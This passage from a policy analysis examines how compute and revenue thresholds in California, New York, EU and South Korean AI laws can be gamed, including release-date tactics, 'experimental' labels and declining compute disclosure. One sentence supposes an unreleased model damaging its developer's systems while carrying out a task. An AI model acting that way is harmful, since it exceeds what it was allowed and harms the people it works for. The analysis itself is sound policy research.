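| Publish basic facts about each new model, such as its intended uses | Yes | Yes |
| Report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Yes | Yes |
| Make no materially misleading statements about catastrophic risk | Yes | Yes |
| Publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk | No | Yes |
| Publish summaries of risk assessments for each new model | No | Yes |
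| Send the state summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months | No | Yes |

California makes developers publish much of this information, while the EU has them send similar information to regulators, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes.

New York's RAISE Act originally used a different financial test. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it. The original version covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). It imposed duties on companies that had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for such models. The act also covered smaller models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distillation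 had cost more than $5 million, according to JD Supra.

Hochul signed the amended act on March 27, 2026, and it now closely follows California's law, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). Legislators replaced the spending test with the $500 million revenue test. They also cut the maximum penalties by 90%, to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The definition of a frontier model in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* mentions only the 10^26 figure, so legislators seem to have dropped the test for distilled models too. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

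### Two companies with the same model

Suppose two companies, Alder and Birch, each train a model above the threshold for the first time, using 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. At Clark's prices, each run costs between $105 million and $150 million. Alder is a startup with rich investors and had $300 million in revenue last year, while Birch had $5 billion.

| Rule | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Report to the government | Report to the government |
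| SB 1047, if signed | All duties | All duties |
| RAISE Act as first signed | All duties | All duties |
| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | Lighter duties | All duties |

The revenue test doesn't affect Birch, but it exempts Alder from publishing a plan for catastrophic risks and assessing its model against that plan, even though Alder's model is just as capable as Birch's and perhaps just as dangerous. California's legislators acknowledged this problem in the law, writing that models from smaller companies might pose significant catastrophic risk in future and require further legislation.

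Alder would gain little by keeping its model below 10^26 FLOP. It would have to cut a third of its training just to avoid having to publish a few facts that most developers publish anyway, report serious incidents, and refrain from misleading statements. Birch could escape all of its duties with the same cut, but it would have a noticeably weaker model and would need to repeat the cut with every later one. Under SB 53, a company that has trained a frontier model remains a frontier developer even if its next model is smaller.

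The incentive is much stronger for a company like Birch, whose first large run would use 1.05 × 10^26 operations. It could avoid all the duties by training on 5% less data. The law counts all of a company's revenue, not just revenue from AI, so a company in this position could easily be a large retailer or carmaker with a modest AI laboratory. Such companies have less reason than a leading AI developer to care about a small loss of capability.

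Staying below the revenue line is harder. Few companies would turn customers away to avoid publishing a safety plan. A startup that expected revenue of $505 million might move $10 million of sales from December to January, but if it kept growing, it would only delay the heavier duties by a year. Splitting into two subsidiaries wouldn't help, because the law adds up the revenue of companies under common control. Auditors and tax authorities also check revenue, while nobody routinely checks training compute.

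The revenue test is therefore harder to game than the compute test, but it is less related to risk. New York's original spending test was a reasonable compromise. It would have covered a startup that had raised billions and sold nothing, because it counted spending on training rather than revenue. But it relied on the developer's own accounts of what each training run cost, which outsiders would have found harder to check than annual revenue.

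### Where coverage is unclear

SB 53 is less precise than the EU's guidelines about which compute to count. It counts the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and "other material modifications", but it doesn't mention synthetic data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^25 FLOP to train a model and another 3 × 10^25 to generate private training text. The total is 1.1 × 10^26 under the EU's guidelines, but in California the developer has a good argument for reporting only 8 × 10^25, because generating text isn't a modification of the model.

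Under the law, a frontier model can also exist without a frontier developer. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 FLOP and publishes it, and an unrelated company fine-tunes it with another 3 × 10^25. The finished model has passed 10^26, but a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough compute to reach the threshold, and on a plain reading neither company has. This wording keeps a hobbyist who fine-tunes a very large open model on a few thousand examples from counting as a frontier developer, but it also leaves a gap much like the one in the EU's one-third rule. The definition adds affiliates' revenue together but doesn't mention their compute, so two subsidiaries of one company might try the same argument, probably with less success.

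The state laws are stricter than the EU's on distillation in one respect. A company that trains a large teacher model and sells only a small student becomes a frontier developer in California as soon as it starts training the teacher above 10^26, even if it never releases the teacher. If the company has enough revenue, it must also report to the state on risks from using the teacher internally. In the EU, the duties depend on whether the teacher counts as being on the market.

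An outsider who wanted to dispute whether SB 53 covers a model would have little evidence, because the law doesn't require a developer to publish the model's training compute or declare that it is a frontier model. A developer can meet its disclosure duties in a system card, but leading companies usually release this technical document with a model anyway, so publishing one doesn't show that the developer thought the law applied.

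### Revising the definitions

Epoch AI projected in 2025 that more than 200 notable models would exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, with 61 in its conservative scenario and 528 in its aggressive one. No known model reached that threshold in 2024, but it could soon cover many ordinary models, as is already happening with the EU's threshold.

California's Department of Technology must recommend changes to the definitions by January 1, 2027, and every year after that. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders can verify the result. Training compute is easy for developers to estimate in advance but hard for outsiders to verify. The department must also follow any federal definition that fits the law's purpose.

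The department can only advise, however, and the legislature has to pass any change. SB 1047 would have had a state agency update the threshold, and the European Commission can amend the EU's threshold. California's process is slower, but companies that want a higher threshold have to persuade elected legislators in public instead of a single agency.

### Federal pressure on the state laws

The Trump administration wants a single, lighter federal policy. In December 2025, the president signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), an executive order that called on the Justice Department to challenge conflicting state laws. It also backed "minimally burdensome" federal regulation, according to Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026). Hochul signed both versions of the RAISE Act regardless. An executive order can't cancel a state law, so the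 administration needs a court ruling or an act of Congress. In July 2026, the Congressional Research Service still described mandatory federal testing as something for Congress to consider, and listed a bill and a discussion draft as the proposals.

Federal officials have meanwhile moved away from compute. Executive Order 14409, of June 2, 2026, directed agencies to identify "covered frontier models" by using classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Companies may then give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before they share it with other trusted partners. Developers can't easily train for tests they haven't seen, and a small, efficient model gets no exemption for using little compute. But the review is voluntary, and the Congressional Research Service warned that this could leave gaps.

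### The same number in South Korea

South Korea also chose 10^26 FLOP for its AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026. The act's enforcement decree requires developers to assess and reduce risks throughout an AI system's life if the system was trained with at least that much compute and meets further conditions about how advanced and risky it is. There is no revenue test, so Alder and Birch would have the same duties.

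The models in the government's own contest are far below the threshold. If SK Telecom trained A.X K1 on 10 trillion tokens, as assumed earlier, it used about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold. At Clark's prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would cost roughly 90 to 130 billion won, at least twice the value of the GPUs that each team received for six months. Korean companies therefore have no reason yet to limit training compute to avoid the safety rules, and the science ministry can encourage them to train larger models for some time before its own rules affect them.

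## Release dates and labels that decide which rules apply

Developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply with the EU's duties for models they released on the EU market before August 2, 2025, even models trained with far more than 10^25 FLOP. For later models, the duties apply from the start. Other rules and promises depend on what a company calls a release, such as "experimental" or "frontier", and a company can change a release's date or name much more easily than it can change a training run.

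### A new product with an old date

EU legislators postponed other parts of the AI Act in 2026 but kept the 2027 date for older models, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. An early release date also brings a lasting advantage. All developers must publish a summary of their training data, but the European Commission lets those with older models omit information that is lost or would be disproportionately hard to recover, as long as they state and justify the gaps.

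It therefore matters which releases count as the same model. The European Commission treats everything a developer builds on one large pre-training run as a single model, and the Act defines placing on the market as the first time a model becomes available in the EU. A new product could therefore count as placed on the market on the date an earlier model from the same run became available there.

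Suppose a developer finishes a pre-training run in early 2025 and starts selling the first version in the EU on July 30. In March 2026, after months of further training, it sells a much stronger version under a new name. The developer can argue that this is still the model it first sold in July 2025, so no summary is due until August 2027. A competitor that released a model from a fresh run just four days after the first developer, on August 3, 2025, had to publish a summary immediately, two years before the first developer's claimed deadline.

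The Commission chose its broad definition partly because developers of systemic-risk models must manage risks throughout a model's life, so a court might reject the argument if developers use it to postpone those duties. The definition also has a drawback for a developer whose model is just below 10^25 FLOP, since later training could take the model over the threshold, but not for a developer already far above it.

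Wilson Sonsini advises companies to work out which of their models benefit from the transition and to document their reasoning. This is ordinary legal advice and isn't evidence that anyone has timed a release to get an early date.

Companies may withdraw some older models completely before the August 2027 deadline, in which case the public may never see summaries of their training data. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company removed GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT in February 2026, and scheduled GPT-4.5 for removal in June and o3 in August. All four predate the cut-off. OpenAI gave low usage as its reason for retiring the last two, and kept all four available to developers through its API.

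### GPT-5's missing summary

A developer must publish the training-data summary by the time a new model goes on the EU market, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, 2025, five days after the cut-off. Four months later, it had still published only one sentence about the model's training data, in the system card, according to Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025). Google's Gemini 3 and Mistral's newest models had no proper summaries either.

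OpenAI would have a defence if it had built GPT-5 on the pre-training run of a model it already sold, because the summary might then not be due until 2027. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* describes each GPT-5 model as the successor to an earlier one, such as GPT-4o or o3, but that word doesn't show whether the two share a pre-training run. OpenAI doesn't appear to have explained publicly why GPT-5 had no summary.

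OpenAI has been clearer about later models. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) states that GPT-5.2 is not a modification of a prior model, so an earlier model's release date cannot apply to it. *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) and *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) state the same about their models. All three also give the date their model went on the EU market.

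| Model | On the EU market | Date of summary | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | December 11, 2025 | July 30, 2026 | 231 days late |
| GPT-5.5 | April 23, 2026 | July 29, 2026 | 97 days late |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 3, 2026 | September 2, 2026 | 1 day early |

OpenAI dated the two late summaries three and four days before the Commission gained the power to impose fines. It labelled both as first versions, so they don't seem to be updates of earlier documents.

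Other companies seem to have waited too. In March 2026, *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reviewed five summaries, mostly from open-source developers, and found none from OpenAI, Google or xAI. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that the research group behind much of that work had found 39 summaries by August 7.

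A more innocent explanation is that the Commission published its template for the summary only shortly before the duty began. That could excuse a delay of a few weeks for GPT-5, but not seven months for GPT-5.2, especially since the small Swiss team behind the Apertus model had already produced a summary that the researchers gave top marks.

The European Commission had also promised leniency to companies that signed its code of practice, as OpenAI, Google and Mistral did. During the first year, it would assume good faith if they hadn't yet carried out all their commitments. A company could have taken this as permission to delay the summary, although the promise concerned the code and the Act itself requires the summary.

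Both Open Future and Blankvoort and colleagues infer that companies waited because nobody could fine them, though no company has said so. The dates support this inference. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra summary on time once late publication could lead to a fine, so it was evidently able to publish on time.

Developers can also decide how many products one summary covers. The AI Accountability Lab found a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI might not need a second summary if it built Sol from Luna. But trend.at's *OpenAI präsentiert neues KI-Modell* (2026) describes Sol as the flagship and Luna as the fast, cheap version, and developers don't usually build a flagship from a smaller model. The two could still share a base model if they differ mainly in how long they reason.

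The lab also found that Google uses one document for a whole family of models, while Anthropic and Mistral publish separate summaries that sometimes give different market dates for models in the same family. A single document makes it harder for outsiders to tell which date applies to which product. The lab thought 20 models lacked a summary that was already due, but AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* gives a preliminary figure of 46, so the count is still uncertain.

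### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

Under the European Commission's guidelines, a model counts as on the EU market once a company offers it there through an API, a download or a chatbot, even for free. Calling the model a preview or an experiment doesn't change that. Labels matter more under voluntary promises, because the company that made the promise also decides what it covers.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 as an "experimental" model and soon opened it to the general public. About three weeks later, it published a model card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests. Google explained the delay by saying that the release was experimental and that the card would follow when the model became generally available.

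That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google of breaking the safety commitments it had made at a 2024 international summit in Seoul. Companies at the summit had promised to be open about the risks of their most advanced models. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments.

Google's explanation is public, but it is not known whether Google chose the "experimental" label to delay the model card. It had used the label for earlier models too, which suggests it was following its usual practice. The label is still a poor reason to delay safety information about a model that anyone can use, because people can misuse the model before general availability.

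OpenAI used a different label in April 2025, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because, it said, the model was "not a frontier model". Asked about its policy, the company pointed to two passages, quoted in CyberScoop's *Outside experts pick up the slack on safety testing*. One was from its newly revised safety framework, which focuses on models that might reach a dangerous capability not covered by an existing report. The other was a 2023 promise to prioritize models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier".

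This policy is reasonable in that if a company has already tested a stronger model for its ability to help build weapons, a weaker one probably adds little danger of that kind. But the 2023 standard is very narrow. Read literally, it excludes every model that only matches a competitor's best, so a company in second place could keep releasing powerful models without the standard ever applying.

A less capable model can also have flaws of its own. SplxAI, a company that tests AI systems for security flaws, ran more than 1,000 simulated cases and reported that GPT-4.1 was three times as likely as GPT-4o to go off topic and allow intentional misuse. SplxAI has a commercial interest in finding such problems, but one of its researchers fairly pointed out that OpenAI had marketed GPT-4.1 as a kind of successor to GPT-4o, so many businesses would switch to it.

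OpenAI published safety results for GPT-4.1 on a new web page in May, when it added the model to ChatGPT. The company's stated reason fits its written policy, and nothing public shows another motive. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued that the policy itself had changed. He thought OpenAI should drop a commitment rather than keep one it wasn't following, but he wanted the company to say more clearly that it had backed away from testing fine-tuned models.

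OpenAI had a firmer basis for not writing a new card for o3-pro that June. It said o3-pro used the same underlying model as o3 and referred readers to the o3 card. Someone with access to the parameters could check whether the two products share them, whereas outsiders can dispute indefinitely whether a model is "frontier". But o3-pro thinks for longer and gives better answers, so the o3 card may understate what o3-pro can do.

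In the first version of the GPT-4.5 system card, dated February 27, 2025, OpenAI (2025) wrote that GPT-4.5 "is not a frontier model", although it was the company's largest language model. OpenAI explained that GPT-4.5 offered no new frontier capabilities compared with the company's reasoning models and did worse than them on most tests of dangerous abilities. OpenAI left the "not a frontier model" sentence out of the final version.

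An OpenAI spokesperson told VentureBeat that the line had turned out to be inaccurate. The same sentence contained a claim that GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4's computational efficiency more than tenfold, and it's unclear from VentureBeat's account which part was wrong. The motive for the original wording is unknown, but it can't have been to avoid publishing a system card, because the sentence appeared in one.

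Without a shared definition of "frontier", people disagreed about whether GPT-4.5 was a frontier model. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* argued that it was, because the public had never been able to test a bigger one. OpenAI's first version judged it by its abilities and said it wasn't. GPT-4.5 would probably count under California's later definition, which depends only on training compute. Interconnects cited estimates of about ten times GPT-4's compute, or roughly 2 × 10^26 FLOP, though outside estimates vary. Under that law, a company can't choose its own meaning of "frontier", though it can dispute how to count its compute.

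### Products withheld from the EU

A company can also avoid the EU's rules by not releasing a model there. Several well-known products have reached Europe late or not at all. The companies' explanations and the circumstances suggest that other laws were the reason, although people often blame "AI regulation" in general.

| Product | Delay | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | Postponed in June 2023, launched in July | Privacy law: the Irish regulator wanted more information |
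| Apple Intelligence | Held back in June 2024, launched on EU iPhones in spring 2025 | Competition law: Apple objected to opening its systems to rivals under the Digital Markets Act |
| Meta's Llama models that interpret images | Withheld from July 2024 | "Unpredictable" regulation, mainly over the use of Europeans' data for training |

The compute threshold explains none of these delays well. EU negotiators agreed on the 10^25 FLOP threshold six months after Google postponed Bard. Apple's objection concerned how its products work with other companies' products, not training compute.

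The most telling case is Meta, which released Llama 3.1 405B in Europe and elsewhere in the same month that it announced it would withhold its image models from Europe. Llama 3.1 405B took almost four times the threshold compute, while the image models withheld that autumn were much smaller. If Meta had been avoiding the compute rule, it would be expected to withhold the larger model and release the smaller ones.

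Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, also signed an open letter with 48 other executives, academics and technologists that criticised "inconsistent regulatory decision making" in Europe. The signatories wanted to make it easier for developers to train AI on European data, according to Pinsent Masons' *Let data be used to train AI, EU urged*. The policy analyst Scott Wallsten complained in GZERO Media's *Meta and Co. ask EU to sync on AI laws* that the letter didn't explain what was inconsistent, but the article cites hints that the letter was aimed at enforcement of the EU's privacy law, the GDPR.

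The evidence for these motives is that the companies stated them or regulators confirmed the problem. The companies wanted the laws changed, so they had reason to exaggerate how much the laws held them back.

More recent delays have had more to do with security. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small number of American companies at the US government's request, trend.at reported. Europeans had to wait for the public release, which OpenAI planned for July 9, about two weeks later, according to *OpenAI a primit aprobarea să lanseze cel mai puternic model al său* (Jucan, 2026).

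Anthropic released Mythos 5, a model with powerful hacking abilities, only to selected partners. The EU's cybersecurity agency got access three months after those partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, three months later* (2026). Anthropic's reason for making the agency wait is unknown, though caution about who could use such a model is a plausible explanation. By contrast, OpenAI announced in June that it would offer its own cybersecurity model to vetted European companies, governments and EU institutions, including the AI Office, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI GPT-5.5-Cyber Reaches EU* (2026). Both companies already had other models well above the compute threshold, so withholding these would hardly have reduced their duties.

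A developer that doesn't want its model on the EU market has to exclude the EU clearly, for example in the model's licence. If another company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. This closes a loophole, but it puts the provider's duties on a company that didn't train the model and may know little about its training data.

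### Models that never go on sale

The EU AI Act places duties on a model's "provider", which it defines as a company that develops a model and places it on the market. A laboratory that does not release its strongest model may therefore have no duties for it, however much compute it used.

The Commission has narrowed this gap by treating internal use of a model as placing it on the market if the use is essential for providing a product or service to others, or affects the rights of people in the EU. But the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before release. The table applies these tests to examples that the guidelines don't discuss.

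| Internal use of an unreleased model | On the EU market? |
|---|---|
| Choosing whom to hire at the company's Paris office | Probably, because it affects applicants' rights |
| Answering customers' support requests | Probably, if the service depends on it |
| Writing code for a product sold in the EU | Unclear, because engineers could write the code without it |
| Running experiments to develop the next model | Probably not, because this is research |

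A company can easily move from one row to another. Staff might first use a model for research and then gradually come to rely on it to run the company's products, without anyone placing it on the market on a particular day.

OpenAI's summary for GPT-5.2 shows that unreleased models can contribute to released ones. In its template, the Commission asks which models generated synthetic training data, including any that aren't on the market. OpenAI answered that it uses "specialized internal and third-party models", without naming them. The public learns that such models exist, but not how capable they are or what tests they have passed.

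Laboratories may also use a finished model for a long time before selling it. GPT-4.5's knowledge ended in 2023, and Interconnects inferred from this that OpenAI had probably completed the model long before its release and had used it internally to help train other models. If this outsider's inference is right, the delay was probably not for legal reasons, since the EU's duties hadn't begun. GPT-4.5 was very expensive to run, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at its launch that the company had run out of GPUs.

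A developer that plans to sell a systemic-risk model in the EU must manage the model's risks from the start of the large pre-training run, which can be well before release. But the Commission asks for notice only of models "to be placed on the EU market". If a company says it has no plans to sell a model, officials have little besides its internal documents to check that claim against.

A model can be dangerous even if its developer never sells it. Thieves could steal its weights, an employee could misuse it, or it could damage the company's systems while carrying out a task. The EU's duties on security and serious incidents may not cover a model that its developer uses only for research. California's SB 53 covers internal use, so a large developer could have to report to the state on a model that it doesn't have to mention to the European Commission.

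## What developers publish about training compute

In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4 without giving its size, hardware or training compute. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models" as the reasons. Biden's executive order on AI came seven months later, and EU negotiators agreed on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP two months after that. Compute thresholds therefore can't have prompted OpenAI to start withholding these details, though they could have prolonged the practice or spread it to other companies.

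### Fewer figures from the largest developers

Epoch AI has training compute figures for a growing share of notable models, but some of those figures are its own estimates, so that share can rise even while developers publish less. It had a figure for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023, or 63%. Since 2010, the number of models with a figure had grown by 18% a year and the number of notable models by 12%, which implies a share of about a third in 2010.

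In *Misinformation by Omission*, Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues (2025) examined what developers themselves had released about 754 notable models. Because they were studying environmental impact, they counted a model as indirectly disclosed if its developer had published training compute data or the weights. Only 17% of models from 2010 to 2018 met this standard. Disclosure improved from 2019 to 2022 and then fell, and developers released no usable information for most notable models from early 2025. They link the decline to the commercial rush after ChatGPT's launch in late 2022.

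Training compute figures are now much easier to find for open-weight models than for closed ones. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) examined 62 systems and found a figure for all 35 open-weight ones, but none for 19 of the 27 closed ones, including every closed model from 2026. Costa chose the systems for a forecasting study, so the shares don't describe the whole industry.

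Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the companies that no longer publish parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. It also found that developers released 80 of 2025's 95 notable models without training code. In 2020, about as many models had open training code as had none.

### Three editions of a transparency index

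The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford and other universities, scores companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators about their main model. One group covers compute, including the hardware, the length of the training run and the energy used.

| Edition | Companies | Who gathered the information | Average score out of 100 | Average for compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers | 37 | 17% |
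| May 2024 | 14 | Companies | 58 | 51% |
| December 2025 | 13 | Companies (7) and researchers (6) | 40.7 | 26% |

Much of the rise in disclosure in 2024 came from asking companies for the information. Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) had companies write their own reports for *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1*, and six disclosed the amount of training compute for the first time. One of them, Writer, which sells AI to businesses, reported 1,024 A100 chips, 74 days, 910,000 GPU-hours and 8.2 × 10^23 FLOP. These figures are inconsistent, because 1,024 chips running for 74 days make 1.8 million GPU-hours. That total implies that the chips ran at 40% of their peak speed, which is normal, while 910,000 GPU-hours would require an implausible 80%. The reported GPU-hours are probably wrong, which outsiders can tell only because Writer also published the other numbers.

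The drop in 2025 is harder to interpret because *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged and made some of the others stricter. It also added four companies, but leaving them out raises the compute average only from 26% to 30%.

IBM and Writer scored 100% on compute, and the other 11 companies averaged 12%. Alibaba, Amazon, Google and xAI each earned one point, for disclosing that they used their own computers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Midjourney scored zero.

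Some companies clearly published less than before. The Israeli developer AI21 Labs reported training compute of 6 × 10^23 FLOP in 2024 but gave no figure for its newer model in 2025. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its compute provider in 2024, then stopped naming one.

Meta's case shows that a lower score doesn't always leave outsiders knowing less. In 2024 it disclosed that it had used 16,000 A100 chips, which reveals little about training compute without the length of the run. In 2025 it gave a total of 7.38 million GPU-hours on H100s for its Llama 4 models instead. Wan and colleagues count this as a regression because Meta no longer gave the number of chips. But at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip, the new figure yields an estimate:

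(7.38 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (4 × 10^14) ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP for the models combined.

The same strictness affects *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026), an audit of 41 releases of downloadable models. Only two releases met the index's full standard for disclosing training compute, but 37 disclosed the size of their training data. For most of those 37, the data size and parameter count are enough to estimate total training compute at least roughly.

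Even open developers are not steadily disclosing more. Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of successive releases and found ten losses and six gains on the compute indicators. DeepSeek's score for all pre-training information fell from 6 out of 24 for V2 to 3 for V4-Flash. OLMo 3, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI, lost credit for disclosing its compute total and provider but gained credit for disclosing its hardware. Islam and Zaman caution that a lost point doesn't show that a developer deliberately withheld anything.

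### Rivalry, law and security

If compute thresholds were the main cause of the silence, disclosure should have fallen as the laws arrived.

| Period | Law | Disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | No US or EU compute threshold | OpenAI withholds GPT-4's details |
| October to December 2023 | Biden signs his order; EU negotiators agree on 10^25 FLOP | Index average for compute is 17%; Inflection AI announces Inflection-2's compute |
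| May to July 2024 | EU AI Act is about to enter into force | Index average reaches 51%; Meta publishes details of Llama 3.1 405B |
| 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order; EU duties begin in August | Index average falls to 26% |
| January to August 2026 | EU enforcement begins on August 2 | Costa finds no compute figure for any closed 2026 model in his sample |

If this explanation were right, the average for compute should have fallen just after the two thresholds appeared, but it tripled. The later decline fits the explanation better, but Wan and colleagues think EU rules had little effect on their 2025 results. The companies had chosen the models for that edition by May 2025, before the EU duties began.

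The EU threshold gives OpenAI, Anthropic and Google little reason to withhold their training compute totals. They already have models far above 10^25 FLOP, and they must report the totals to the Commission whether or not they publish them. Meta and Nvidia published enough after the EU deal for Epoch AI to calculate 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B and 1.8 × 10^25 for Nemotron-4 340B. A company close to the threshold would have a better reason to withhold its total, since publishing a figure such as 1.05 × 10^25 would show that its model had crossed the threshold. No company is known to have withheld a figure for this reason.

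Companies themselves mostly cite rivalry. Google told the index that FLOP totals and parameter counts together "could give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach". Anthropic also cited competition. The concern is reasonable because anyone with two of the three numbers in the usual formula can work out the third. For Llama 3.1 405B,

D = C / (6 × N) = (3.8 × 10^25) / (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 16 trillion tokens.

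A competitor would learn how Meta had divided its compute between model size and training data. But this is a much better reason to withhold the parameter count than to withhold a rounded compute total on its own.

Google also warned that the numbers could help "bad actors" reverse-engineer its models. This is less convincing, because a compute total doesn't help anyone steal a model's weights, and both Google and Anthropic disclosed enough about how they protect their weights to earn a point on the index.

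Legal risk better explains why developers withhold information about training data. Wan and colleagues point to copyright lawsuits, one of which Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. These suits concern whose work a developer used, which is consistent with Islam and Zaman's finding that 37 of 41 releases disclosed the amount of data but only three adequately described the mix of subjects. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) reports that the share of open-model downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from over 79% in 2022 to 39% in 2025.

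Competition best explains why developers withhold their training compute figures. Companies racing to sell the strongest models were the first to withhold them, before the compute thresholds existed, and they still disclose the least.

### What officials can see

The EU privately gets much of the information that developers don't publish, through notifications and the technical documentation that the AI Office can request. The EU's code of practice provides a standard form for this documentation, which includes the parameter count, training time and compute.

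The public has no right to see any of this. The code only encourages companies to consider publishing what they have documented, and Wan and colleagues note that the Act requires little public disclosure from model developers. The Act's main public requirement, the training-data summary, covers data rather than compute.

Officials can therefore get a detailed compute figure for a closed model while outsiders get nothing. Developers of open-source models below the threshold are exempt from the documentation, but outsiders can often work out the compute themselves.

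Confidential reporting addresses Google's objection because competitors never see the figure, but it also means outsiders can't help check it. If a company told the AI Office that a model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train, a former employee or independent researcher with good evidence for 1.3 × 10^25 wouldn't know there was a discrepancy to report.

### Guessing compute from test scores

When developers don't publish their training compute, trackers have to work it out themselves. The table shows how Epoch AI reached its conclusions about the 33 models it placed above 10^25 FLOP in mid-2025.

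| Main basis | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Total stated by the developer | 1 | Inflection-2 |
| Parameters and training data | 7 | Llama 3.1 405B, Nemotron-4 340B |
| Hardware and training time | 3 | GPT-4, Grok-3 |
| Reported cost or a comparison with another model | 3 | Mistral Large, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Benchmark scores, alone or with other evidence | 9 | GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro |
| Likely growth from earlier models | 2 | Claude Opus 4 |
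| No figure, only a judgement that the model is above the threshold | 8 | o3, Sora |

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic made 19 of the 33 models, and none of those 19 is in the first two rows.

When Epoch AI estimates training compute from benchmark scores, it assumes that a model with a higher score probably took more compute. A developer that tunes its model to the benchmarks therefore also raises that estimate. Suppose that models near the EU threshold of 10^25 FLOP typically gain four points on a benchmark each time their compute doubles. A developer trains a model with 7 × 10^24 FLOP, then buys practice tasks that add four points on most benchmarks with little extra compute. Epoch AI's method would put the model at about 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP, above the threshold.

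Epoch AI limits this problem by taking the median across benchmarks, so tuning for a single benchmark makes little difference. But it relies on well-known benchmarks, which developers have the most reason to tune for. The error also grows near the top of a benchmark, where the curve flattens and a few extra points can raise the compute estimate severalfold. An efficient training method makes a model appear to have used more compute than it did, as probably happened with Qwen2.5 72B.

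Leaderboards can also affect which models are listed. Epoch AI used Chatbot Arena, among other rankings, to find models that might be above 10^25 FLOP. It also judged that OpenAI's video model Sora was above the threshold, partly because viewers preferred its videos to those of Meta's Movie Gen. There is no sign that any developer has tuned a model to make it look larger, and most would gain more from higher scores than from looking larger.

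The loop also weakens research on whether compute is a good measure of capability. If a tracker infers a model's compute from its test scores, the two will correlate closely partly because the tracker assumed they would. Costa found only seven systems with both a compute estimate and a result on a widely used measure of how long a task AI can complete. All seven were closed models, the kind whose compute outsiders most often have to guess.

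Models are missing from the data when their developers don't publish figures and trackers don't estimate them. The largest published parameter counts have stayed near one trillion for three years, which Stanford HAI attributes at least partly to missing figures. A reader who took these counts at face value would conclude that models had stopped growing.

### Publishing to be counted

Being measured also gives some companies a reason to publish more. In 2024, six companies disclosed their training compute for the first time when they reported to an index that would publicly score them. IBM raised its total score from 64 to 95 in 2025, and formatted almost every answer like the examples the index's researchers had supplied. Although IBM was working towards the score, the public still learned how much compute it had used.

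This incentive seems to work best on companies that would give away little by disclosing. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. The company Writer spent $7 million to $8 million on its model. Both sell mainly to businesses, which may want to know how a supplier built its product, and a competitor would learn much less from their figures than from OpenAI's.

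Epoch AI's list of notable models gives the largest companies less reason to disclose training details, because their models can qualify through users, performance or an estimated training cost. OpenAI and Google disclosed little but had the most notable models of any company in 2025, with 19 and 12 respectively. A less famous developer, such as one of the teams in South Korea's contest, has more to gain from publishing the parameter and token counts that let Epoch AI calculate its training cost.

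Companies can also decline to take part. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers that the index's researchers contacted wrote a report. In 2025, only seven of 23 did, and one company said its team was too busy. The researchers scored six of the other 16 from public information and left out the remaining ten, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Apple.

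## Rules and lists that are harder to game

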